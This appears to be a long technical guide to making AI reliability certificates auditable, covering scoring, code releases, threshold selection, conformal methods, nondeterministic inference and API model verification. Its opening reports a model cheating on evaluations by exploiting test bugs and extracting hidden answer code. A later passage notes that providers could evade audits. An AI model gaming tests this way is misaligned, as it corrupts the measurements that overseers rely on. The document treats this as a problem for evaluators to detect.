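Scoring rules can have a much larger effect than the choice of curve. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

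- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably.

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust, but publishing all of them was much more useful than publishing only the first, because readers can see that the result depends mainly on a scoring decision. A developer can make the same check possible for a certificate by giving disputed responses their own category in the released data. If the file records only "pass" or "fail", an auditor can't tell which responses were disputed and score them differently.

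### What the code release should contain

The release needs the code at a fixed commit, a saved version with its own identifier, because the latest version may not reproduce the published result. For example, METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and corrected its method in March, so an auditor running the corrected code would get a different number from the one first published. Both versions should stay available, with a note explaining the change.

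The developer should also pin the dependencies by specifying the exact version of every software library the code uses. Libraries can differ in their defaults. In Python, for example, NumPy divides by n when it computes a variance and pandas divides by n − 1. A container, which packages the code with its libraries, makes it easier for the auditor to use the same versions, but the developer should also list them in case the container stops working.

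The code should take as input the individual records behind the count, with any weights. A file that contains only "36" and "1,000" lets an auditor check the formula but not the count.

Next to the inputs, the developer should publish the expected output, including the number of failures, the denominator, the bound to several decimal places and the verdict. For the assistant, the core of the calculation is short enough to print in full:

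```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binom

failures, n = 36, 1000
alpha, delta = 0.05, 0.05

upper = beta.ppf(1 - delta, failures + 1, n - failures)  # about 0.047
p_value = binom.cdf(failures, n, alpha)                  # about 0.021
certified = p_value <= delta                             # True
```

This calculation should give the same result every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Methods that use random resampling, such as METR's confidence intervals, also need a published seed and a stated tolerance.

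Finally, the release should include tests on simulated data with a known risk. The most useful test generates 10,000 samples of 1,000 labels from a model that fails exactly 5% of the time. Correct code for the exact test should certify 430 of them, give or take 40. If a programming error allowed 39 failures instead of 38, the count would be about 600. If the code used the conformal rule by mistake, the count would be about 4,800. A test with only 100 samples would be too small to reveal the off-by-one error, which would produce about six certificates instead of four.

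The developer should repeat the simulation with a failure rate of 3.6%, where about two thirds of the samples should pass. Without this second run, code that never certifies anything would look safe. These tests can find errors in the code but not in its assumptions, because the simulated labels are independent by design and the real ones may not be.

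## Showing how the threshold was derived

The fictional assistant's cut-off of 0.62 comes from labelled data, but its 5% limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. An auditor therefore needs the reasons for the limit as well as the calculation behind the cut-off.

### Why 5% and not 1%

The assistant's 36 failures pass the exact binomial test with a 5% limit on the failure rate, but a 1% limit would allow only four. Nothing in the data favours either limit, so the developer has to publish which one it chose, who made the choice and when, and what reasoning about harm it was based on.

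One way to derive the limit, proposed by Kotte, is to divide the cost of withholding an answer by the cost of an error. If a clerk answers withheld questions at £4 each and the average failure costs £80, the limit is 5%. Kotte calls this ratio the optimal target, but it looks more like a break-even point. At a 5% failure rate, 100 answers produce five failures, which cost £400, the same as sending all 100 questions to a clerk. On these figures, the assistant is worth running only if its failure rate is well below 5%.

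The break-even limit also depends heavily on how the developer prices the worst failures. Suppose 30 of the 36 failures are billing slips that cost £20 each and six are pieces of dangerous advice. The average failure costs £80 only if each piece of dangerous advice is priced at £380, a figure few people would defend. At £10,000 each, the average rises to about £1,700 and the break-even limit falls to 0.24%. If a harm has no sensible price, the developer could justify the limit another way, for example by comparing it with how often the clerks get such questions wrong.

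Research papers are poor precedents for choosing a threshold. Kotte tests limits of up to 40% and considers 30% or 40% useful for triage when there would otherwise be no guarantee. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) sets some limits at three quarters of a model's own error rate, which for the weakest model means accepting errors in half of its answers. These limits are reasonable for comparing methods, but they aren't judgements about how much error customers should have to tolerate.

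It also matters when the developer set the limit. If they picked it after seeing 36 failures, the upper bound of 4.7% would still be valid, because it is calculated without using the limit. But "within the limit" would then mean only that the developer had picked a number above 4.7%. A late change does more damage when the limit also determines the cut-off, because changing the limit then changes the system.

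### From the limit to a cut-off

The cut-off has to come from labelled data, even if the score is supposed to be the probability of failure. Messoudi and Mansar tested a rule that let through every input scoring below 5%, with the aim of keeping the error rate within 5%. The rule let through at least some test inputs in 34 combinations of model and dataset, and in 23 of those the error rate exceeded the limit, once by 73 percentage points.

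Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general procedure for this, Learn then Test. Suppose an earlier version of the assistant used a confidence score and sent a draft only if the score was at least λ. The developer has 1,000 labelled calibration questions and wants at most 5% of the answers sent to fail, with 95% confidence. The procedure would be:

1. List the candidate cut-offs before looking at the labels.
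2. For each candidate, count the answers sent and the failures among them.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly 5%.
4. Certify the candidates for which this chance is small enough, using a rule that allows for the number of tests.
5. Choose the certified candidate that answers the most questions. If no candidate passes, send every question to a clerk.

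The data might look like this:

| Cut-off λ | Answers sent | Failures | Failure rate | Chance of so few failures at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 28 | 3.5% | 2.6% |

A fixed-sequence scan tests the candidate thresholds in a set order, each at the full permitted error of 5%, and stops at the first failure. Here the scan starts at 0.9. The thresholds 0.9 and 0.8 pass but 0.7 fails, so the scan returns 0.8. It never tests 0.6, which would have passed if the developer had planned to test it alone.

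The scan is valid because it stops at the first cut-off it can't certify. It can certify a cut-off whose true failure rate is over 5% only if it certifies the first such cut-off in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Kotte points out that this holds even if the failure rate goes up and down as the cut-off is lowered.

Other rules give different results on the same counts:

| Rule | Cut-off returned | Questions answered | Valid if fixed in advance? |
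|---|---|---|---|
| Scan down from 0.9, stop at the first failed test | 0.8 | 40% | Yes |
| Scan up from 0.6, stop at the first failed test | 0.6 | 80% | Yes |
| Test all four with 1.25% of error each (a Bonferroni correction) | 0.8 | 40% | Yes |
| Test all four with 5% of error each, keep the lowest that passes | 0.6 | 80% | No |

The invalid rule could certify a bad cut-off up to 20% of the time. But it and the upward scan both return 0.6, so an auditor who knows only that the developer "chose 0.6 with Learn then Test" can't tell which was used. The grid size also matters, because a Bonferroni correction over 20 candidates tests each at the 0.25% level, where 0.8 no longer passes.

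Even the starting point of the scan can decide the result. At a threshold of 0.97, the assistant sent only 40 answers. None failed, but a sample with no failures needs at least 59 answers to pass the test, so a downward scan that began there would stop immediately and certify nothing. The release should therefore include the full grid, the scan order, the stopping rule and any correction for multiple tests, with evidence that the developer fixed them before seeing the labels.

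The current assistant's claim depends less on these details because the developer tested the finished system on 1,000 fresh questions, and that test is valid however the developer chose the 0.62 threshold. Without a final test, the threshold procedure is the only basis for the guarantee.

### Methods that need a monotone loss

A loss is monotone if a stricter filter can never increase it. In the example, failures as a share of all 1,000 questions are monotone, rising from 0.2% to 1.0%, 2.4% and 2.8% as the cut-off falls. Failures as a share of answers sent are not monotone, because the rate drops from 4.0% to 3.5% when the cut-off falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The 200 answers that scored between 0.6 and 0.7 contained only four failures, so adding them lowered the rate.

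Risk-controlling prediction sets, a method from 2021, give a high-confidence guarantee for monotone losses. The developer starts with the strictest cut-off, computes an upper bound on the risk, and loosens the cut-off while the bound stays within the limit. The developer needs no correction for multiple tests, because the true risk crosses the limit only once and the procedure can fail only by passing that point. Applied to the share of all questions that fail, the method would return a cut-off of 0.6, since 28 failures in 1,000 are well within the 38 allowed.

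Conformal risk control also needs a monotone loss, and its guarantee is only marginal. It picks the loosest cut-off that passes the rule given earlier, which at 0.6 gives 29/1,001, or 2.9%. As Balaji notes, the method doesn't apply directly to the share of sent answers that are wrong, although putting that rate into the same formula gives 29/801, or 3.6%, which also looks acceptable. Wang and colleagues explain that sending an extra correct answer makes it easier to stay within the limit and sending an extra wrong one makes it harder, so the usual argument for taking the loosest cut-off no longer holds.

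Whether a loss is monotone can also depend on the criterion. Cherian and colleagues filter individual statements out of an answer, and assume that an empty answer has no loss and that deleting statements never increases the loss. These assumptions hold when the failures are false statements, but they wouldn't both hold for the electricity supplier if a missing safety warning counted as a failure, because the filter could delete the warning and leave the rest of the answer.

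According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), risk control of this kind works regardless of the model's quality or the data's distribution. A poor score doesn't break the guarantee, but it usually means the system answers fewer questions.

An auditor should check the algorithm itself rather than rely on its name. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it is a fixed-sequence scan in the style of Learn then Test, with a high-confidence guarantee.

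### A 95% that covers only the selected outputs

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) offers a different kind of guarantee. Its method selects outputs from a batch as trustworthy and guarantees that, on average, at least 95% of those selected meet the criterion. The guarantee doesn't cover the rest, which people can review.

The method starts with reference outputs whose alignment is known and splits them at random into a training set and a calibration set. The developer trains a model on the training set to predict how well an output will meet the criterion. Each new output then gets a p-value:

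p = (1 + number of failed calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (number of calibration outputs + 1)

A low p-value means that few failed calibration outputs scored as high as the new output. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, then selects the k outputs with the smallest p-values in a batch of m, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. With 500 new outputs and α at 5%, selecting 100 of them requires the 100th smallest p-value to be at most 1%. With 1,000 calibration outputs, no more than nine failed ones can score as high as the new output with that p-value.

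The procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of failures among the selected outputs across batches. If a batch has no selected outputs, its share counts as zero. Suppose the method selected nothing in half of all batches and 10% of its selections failed in the other half. The false discovery rate would be 5%, but everyone who received a selected output would face a 10% failure rate.

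The cut-off also depends on the batch, so the method might select a response in one batch and reject it in another. An auditor therefore needs the whole batch to recompute a selection. The guarantee is much weaker for the assistant, which answers one question at a time. With a batch of one, it ensures only that there is at most a 5% chance that the assistant answers a question and the answer fails. If the assistant answered 20% of questions, up to a quarter of its answers could fail.

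Gui and colleagues use "alignment" for any desired property of an output. In their question-answering experiments, an answer counts as aligned if its text-overlap score against a reference answer is at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a fairly weak test of correctness, and a reader who saw only "95% aligned" would probably assume a stricter one.

Balaji tests a variant that divides by the number of failed calibration outputs instead of the total. With 1,000 calibration outputs, 36 of them failures, and α at 5%, this variant selects either at least 54% of a batch or nothing. The formula used by Gui and colleagues can select as little as 2%. Both are forms of conformal selection, so the release should include the exact formula.

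### 716 attempts at a certificate

Kotte measured how often threshold selection succeeds in practice, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and six confidence scores. The tasks include finding names in text, answering factual questions and extracting data into a fixed format. Kotte tested 179 usable combinations of model, dataset and score at limits of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. For each configuration, Kotte used 60% of the data to choose the threshold and the other 40% to check it.

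At 90% confidence, even the betting bound, the best of the three, certified only 80 of the 716 configurations (11%). Most of these were easy tasks. The 88 configurations whose losses had a variance below 0.1 account for 72 of the certificates, and the other 628 account for only eight.

To see whether the particular split mattered, Kotte repeated the analysis on 200 new random splits:

| Bound | Original split | Average over 200 splits | Middle 95% of splits |
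|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 53.1 | 51–56 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 72.4 | 68–75 |
| Betting | 80 | 82.4 | 79–86 |

The totals are stable for this collection of tasks but less informative about other tasks. When Kotte resampled the configurations themselves, the range for betting widened to 64–96.

No certified configuration exceeded its limit on the test data in the original split. Over five splits, one configuration did so once, out of 261 to 409 certificates depending on the bound. That is far below the permitted 10%, so the bounds appear conservative here.

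Some of the failures to certify may come from the scan rather than the models. The scan starts at the strictest cut-off on the grid that leaves at least 20 answers. With exactly 20 answers, none of the three bounds can pass at any of the four limits, even if every answer is correct. If the scores are spread out, the scan could stop at its first step, before reaching a looser cut-off that would pass.

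The paper also illustrates why the release should include the search rule. An earlier version of Kotte's code searched the whole grid without the stopping rule. Kotte writes that all reported results use the corrected procedure, but several appendix passages describe their values as coming from the "original run". One of the tables there marks more than two dozen test violations, while the main text reports none among certified configurations. The table may predate the correction. An auditor would need the code to check this, and Kotte promises to release it on publication.

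### The abstention floor

If a model fails too often, no choice of cut-off can meet the limit without withholding many answers. Let μ be the failure rate without a filter, and suppose the filter lets through a share p of the answers. Failures among those answers can make up at most αp of all questions. The withheld answers can at worst all be failures, which adds 1 − p. So μ is at most αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives

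share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte's largest model had a risk of 24% when it extracted names from news articles. With a limit of 10%, any valid filter must withhold at least

(0.24 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 15.6%

The smallest model had a risk of 42%, so its floor is 35.6%. Only a better model or a looser limit can lower the floor, not a larger calibration set or a tighter bound. Estimating μ is therefore a useful first step, and it takes only a few hundred labelled examples.

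The floor assumes a score that ranks every failure below every correct answer, and real scores rank them much less accurately. If the earlier version of the assistant failed on 120 of the 1,000 calibration questions with no filter, the floor for a 5% limit would be 7.4%. A perfect score could then meet the limit by withholding 74 questions, while the certified cut-off of 0.8 withholds 600.

Kotte presents the floor as the main reason so few configurations passed at strict limits. This seems only partly right, because the floor sets a minimum on abstention but doesn't rule out a certificate. The largest model got no certificate at the 10% limit on the task with a modest floor of 15.6%. The weakness of the two scores available for that model probably matters more. Averaged over the other models, those scores were barely better than chance at separating good extractions from bad ones.

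### Small calibration sets

Balaji studied what happens when a developer has only tens to a few hundred labels. Seven open-weight models attempted school-level mathematics problems, and several scores predicted whether each solution was correct. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems.

With a Bonferroni correction over G candidate cut-offs, the smallest number of error-free answers that can pass is

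ln(G/δ) / −ln(1 − α), rounded up

For the assistant, with α and δ at 5%, a grid of 20 candidates raises the minimum number of error-free answers from 59 to 117. In Balaji's study, which used 90% confidence, a 5% limit required 104 error-free answers. Four of the seven calibration sets were smaller than that.

Small samples also make certificates rare, and a procedure that rarely issues them deserves the extra suspicion described earlier. Balaji simulated this with a known error rate to tell which certificates were false. In one setting, the procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were false. Over all draws, it issued a false certificate at most 0.3% of the time, well within the permitted 10%. In a more favourable setting, it issued a certificate in 56% of draws, and only 0.3% of those were false.

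The false certificates were usually close to correct, with a typical error rate 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms (for a 5% limit, between 5.2% and 5.6%). They are still worth checking for, because a developer publishes only the certificates it obtains. The developer should also estimate by simulation, before labelling anything, the chance that its procedure would issue a certificate, and publish that estimate.

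Balaji also found that small samples yield more certificates if the developer fixes a sequence of cut-offs on training data and starts the scan at one with enough answers that it could pass. At a limit of three quarters of each model's error rate, this raised the share of draws that ended in a certificate from 10% with the Bonferroni grid to 28%. The share of solutions accepted rose from 5% to 16%, which is still low.

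Shen (2026) reports similar difficulties in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence, and Shen used 200 questions per task for calibration. Three of the 22 model-task combinations were certified at a 20% error limit, and none were at 10%. With 20 candidate cut-offs and 95% confidence, a 10% limit allows only eight errors in 200 answers. A model with a true error rate of 8%, which is below the limit, would typically make 16.

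### When the questions change

All of these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration data. Kotte tested this assumption by choosing a cut-off on one dataset and applying it to another, such as from news articles to social media posts, or from trivia questions to Google queries. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, the models answered almost no questions.

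This was a severe test because the models' risk on the new datasets was between 40% and 84% without a filter, so even a perfect filter would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers. Balaji's results suggest that what matters most is whether the new task is harder or easier. The error rate exceeded the limit in 40 of 45 transfers to a harder task and in none of the 27 transfers to an easier one. For the electricity supplier, a complicated new tariff would be a good reason to recalibrate, while a run of simple questions about meter readings would be less worrying.

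An adaptive method, which adjusts the cut-off as feedback arrives, also exceeded the limit in 14 of Kotte's 16 transfers. Another method, which was also given the correct result for withheld answers, had no violations because it withheld whatever it couldn't certify. Kotte proves that a system that receives feedback only on the answers it sends can't guarantee its error rate under arbitrary change unless it stops answering. The supplier should therefore have people label withheld drafts as well as the answers customers receive.

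The developer can also cause the change. Suppose the assistant starts generating 32 drafts per question and sends the one with the highest confidence score. This favours wrong drafts that the scoring model rates highly. When Balaji selected the best of 32 solutions, the error rate among accepted solutions rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the limit in three of the four cases in which the procedure still issued certificates. The developer therefore needs a new cut-off when the number of drafts changes, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

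### Reporting the abstention rate

In Shen's study, one model received the same certificate on two tasks, for an error rate of at most 20%. It answered 99.8% of the test questions on school science, but only 43.6% of those designed around common misconceptions. Without these percentages, a reader would have no reason to think that the model was less useful on the second task.

The assistant's abstention rate also determines what the 5% limit means to a customer, because the claim counts each stock message as a pass. If 600 of the 1,000 responses in the final test had been stock messages, 9% of the 400 real answers would have failed, almost twice the limit.

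An overall abstention rate can hide large differences between groups of customers. The assistant might answer nearly every billing question and send nearly every question about legal rights to a clerk. The certificate then doesn't cover the clerks' mistakes, and customers with legal questions wait longer. The developer should report the abstention rate for each type of question and what happens to the questions the assistant doesn't answer.

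Systems that delete parts of an answer need a similar figure for how much text they keep. In an example from Cherian and colleagues about the shingles vaccine, a filter set to a 90% probability of leaving no false statements removed almost the whole answer, while one set to 63% kept nearly all of it. Across their medical questions, a standard filter at the 90% level kept 24% of the statements on average, and an improved score raised this to 39%. Without this figure, a developer could report that such a system answers every question even when little of each answer is left.

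The supplier should keep publishing the abstention rate after launch, since it can measure the rate without labelling anything. If the assistant withheld 20% of answers in the final test and withholds 35% six months later, the questions or the model have probably changed, and the cut-off needs checking. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the assistant could be confidently wrong about a new kind of question.

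## Identifying the tested model and rerunning it

Rerunning the fictional assistant's 1,000 prompts checks the original result only if the auditor queries the same system the developer tested. The label "version 2.1" doesn't guarantee this, because the responses depend on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and on everything the developer and the model's provider build around them.

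### What "the same model" includes

| Component | A change that could alter the assistant's responses |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further and keeps the name |
| Number format | The provider stores the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, a form of quantization |
| System prompt | A new instruction to be brief leads the model to drop safety warnings |
| Filter | A new scoring model gives different scores, so 0.62 lets through different drafts |
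| Tools | A tariff lookup returns prices without tax |
| Decoding settings | The temperature rises, or the provider adds a penalty for repeated words |
| Serving software | A new version has different defaults |
| Hardware | A different GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) rounds its sums differently |

Serving software, also called an inference engine, loads the weights and generates the text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on six engines with the same weights, prompts, settings and GPU. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference engine and 61.9% on another. A larger model's scores on the same problems, however, stayed within 0.1 points across all six engines. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to engine defaults, which a user can correct, and partly to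 rounding.

In a separate test, the small model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. A shift one sixth as large would raise the assistant's failure rate from 3.6% to over 5%. Yet Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

The assistant's certificate covers the whole system, including the filter and the stock message. Suppose the language model fails on 8% of questions when its drafts aren't filtered. The 5% claim would then hold only for the whole system, so another company that used the model without the filter couldn't rely on the certificate. A certificate for the model alone wouldn't cover the assistant either, because the system prompt and tools could cause other failures. The developer should therefore state in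 the claim whether it certified a model or a deployed system.

The guarantee ends if any component in the table changes, as it does if any other term of the claim changes. After a minor change, such as an engine update, a rerun can show whether the failure rate changed enough to matter.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

A model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score and should therefore give the same response every time. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a large Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,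 New York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences arise in five steps:

1. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
2. To calculate each score, a GPU adds up thousands of numbers, and it can split a sum into parts that it computes at the same time. The fastest way to split the sum depends on how many requests the GPU is handling, so the software changes the split with the size of the batch.
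3. The server groups requests from different users into batches, which are larger when it is busy. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.
4. These differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model picks the other one.
5. The model uses its earlier tokens to choose the next one, so one changed token can change the rest of the response.

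According to Thinking Machines Lab, the operations a model normally uses to generate text add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that responses vary because the GPU's cores work in parallel and add their results in whatever order they finish. A server that received exactly the same batches would also repeat its responses, but an auditor can't control what other users send.

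Different hardware can also change the order of addition. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 competition problems in AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, so the best and worst of the 12 results were at least 17 points apart. The abstract describes the standard deviation as "up to 9% variation".

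On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about one point. AIME scores vary more partly because each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. Reasoning models also write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives repeated runs more chances to diverge. Using 32-bit numbers removed the variation on AIME'24 and reduced it to 0.12 points on the larger set.

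Rounding should matter less for the assistant, which writes short answers and runs at a temperature of 0.7, so its responses differ between runs anyway. It is a bigger problem for an auditor checking that the stored responses are genuine, because the most convincing check would be to regenerate them exactly.

### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch invariance, which means the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The open-source engine SGLang adopted the approach in the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

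Batch-invariant software is slower because one fixed order can't be the fastest for every batch size. Two systems avoid part of this slowdown. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) generates text in the usual way. If a request needs exact repetition, it then recomputes the text in blocks of a fixed size and regenerates whatever follows the first mismatch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, so the software always uses the same order.

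| Measured by | Test | Standard software | Batch-invariant software | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short responses from a small model | 26 seconds | 42 seconds | – |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needs exact repetition | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second | 911 tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues | One generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds | 32.6 milliseconds |

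Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when every request had to be exactly repeatable. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant software. The two groups used different models, and each was comparing the older approach with its own system, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for another developer.

Even a fourfold slowdown would hardly matter for a certification test, because labelling 1,000 responses by hand takes far more work. The developer could run the test in deterministic mode and serve customers with the faster software, as long as it disclosed this and checked that the failure rates were similar.

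Exact repetition is also possible at a temperature of 0.7. CoRun ties the random numbers to each request, so the same seed gives the same response. Its guarantee doesn't cover changes to the GPU type, software version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system designed to give identical results across GPU types by using only arithmetic operations that follow a common rounding standard. An auditor without such a system needs the same type of GPU as the developer.

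### Silent updates and retired models

If another company hosts the model, the developer may not know when it changes. Suppose the provider updates the model after the developer has collected 600 of the 1,000 responses. The 36 failures would then be counted across two different models, and the certificate wouldn't be valid for either.

Collecting all the responses within a few hours reduces this risk. The developer can also send a few fixed prompts many times before, during and after the test. Rounding can change long responses, so the developer should compare how often each of the first few tokens appears instead of expecting identical text.

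A provider can also make a model worse without updating its weights. *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists quantization, engine bugs, faulty chat templates (the code that formats a conversation for the model) and changes to the provider's configuration as possible causes. It recommends a small trial run to check that results are broadly consistent with published scores. Such a run should catch a serious fault, but the assistant's failure rate could rise by two percentage points with no visible change on a benchmark.

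Once a provider retires a model, an auditor without the weights can't rerun the test. The auditor can still recompute and re-score the results, so the certificate can be checked as a record of a past system. It doesn't carry over to the replacement model, even if the names are similar. A developer should ask for the retirement date before it starts labelling, since a certificate for a model with three months left is unlikely to be worth the cost. The developer can avoid the problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy.

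### Testing which model an API serves

Developers who buy access through a reseller may not get the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, and found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model endpoints from three of the services with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen prompts, and 11 failed. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API but about 37% through the resellers.

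Harmfulness scores through the resellers were also unreliable, ranging from below the official score to nearly twice as high. Zhang and colleagues chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the 11 failures out of 24 don't give a failure rate for the whole market. They also treat a fingerprint match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time they wrote the paper, so an auditor could not rerun tests made through those four.

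A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. If the substitute handled 10% of the assistant's questions and failed on 20% of those, the overall failure rate would rise from 3.6% to about 5.2%.

One approach, model equality testing, compares a sample of API responses with a sample from the claimed model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when a provider substituted 20% of responses, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. Detection is even harder because honest providers can run the same model under different settings and get quite different text.

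Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by scoring each response separately. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, but only text from the API:

1. The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the API and uses the weights to calculate the surprisal of each returned token, which is higher for less probable tokens.
2. Each response gets a score, z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation. If a response has a total surprisal of 60, and the claimed model would produce 40 on average with a standard deviation of 5, its score is 4.
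3. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This absorbs most of the effect of settings that shift every response, while responses from another model still stand out.
4. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with a limit. To set the limit, the auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

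In the four main settings, the test allowed five to eight such responses out of 200. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The next table shows how often it detected a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of 200 requests with something else.

| Substitute | Responses of up to 30 tokens | Responses of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
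| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute, so the detection rate depends on how a company serves a model as well as on which model it is. A test that detects no substitution is therefore weak evidence that the provider isn't using an older release. In the same study, two older methods, model equality testing and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tested on, although Mei and colleagues had adapted both to their own setup.

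The test also wouldn't reliably detect 4-bit quantization, since endpoints with 4-bit weights passed when responses were short. It did flag an endpoint documented as adding its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. A flag therefore shows that something differs from the expected configurations, but not that the provider swapped the model. For the assistant, the auditor would need the unfiltered drafts, because the model didn't generate the stock message.

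These checks assume that the provider treats auditors like other customers. A provider that recognised an audit could serve the right model until the audit ended, so auditors should use ordinary accounts and realistic prompts. Stronger checks are possible if the provider cooperates. Mei and colleagues cite TOPLOC and DiFR, two 2025 methods for verifying a model's computations despite rounding differences. These could help show which model produced a response, but auditors would still need to test the failure rate separately.

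### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, with the full configuration | Regenerate the responses, run new prompts, and check stored responses against the weights | Customers receive responses from this system |
| Frozen private endpoint, a copy that the developer keeps unchanged | Rerun the test and try new prompts while the endpoint exists | The endpoint runs the version that the developer tested and deployed |
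| Public API | Test what customers receive today | The system hasn't changed since certification |
| Stored transcripts alone | Relabel the responses and recompute the bound | The named system produced them, and none are missing |

Open weights give the auditor the most options, though secure access to unpublished weights could offer many of them. If the developer generated the 1,000 responses in deterministic mode and recorded the seeds, an auditor with the same GPU type and software should get the same text, and any mismatch would need an explanation. If the developer didn't use deterministic mode, the auditor could still apply the surprisal test to the stored drafts, because it needs only the prompts, the text and the weights. Mei and colleagues evaluated the test on API responses, so its power for this purpose is uncertain.

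A frozen endpoint is probably the best option for a closed model, but it shows only how the frozen copy behaves. The auditor should also send a sample of prompts to the public service and compare the failure rates. If the rates clearly differ, the certificate may be accurate for the frozen copy but out of date for the version customers use.

### Archiving an agent's environment

Agents act through tools, so their results depend on databases, websites and software that can change after the test. Suppose the supplier gives the assistant a tool that looks up tariffs, and prices change in October. In a November rerun, the assistant would quote the new prices, and a labeller with the old price list would mark correct answers as failures. The developer should archive the tools, the database as it stood on the day of the test, and the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent worked).

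A working copy of a tool is much more useful than a recording of its replies. Researchers at Princeton University report that agents often get different results on the same task under identical conditions. During a rerun, the assistant might look up a tariff it didn't check the first time, and a recording would not contain the reply to that lookup. The developer can rarely copy a live website completely, so it should list the pages it saved.

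The transcripts should include every tool call and reply, not just the final answer. Princeton researchers used full transcripts from a customer service benchmark to find that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested, which the final accuracy scores didn't show.

### What to release

| Release | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash of the weight files, or the provider's identifier for a fixed snapshot | A general name such as "latest" can refer to different models over time |
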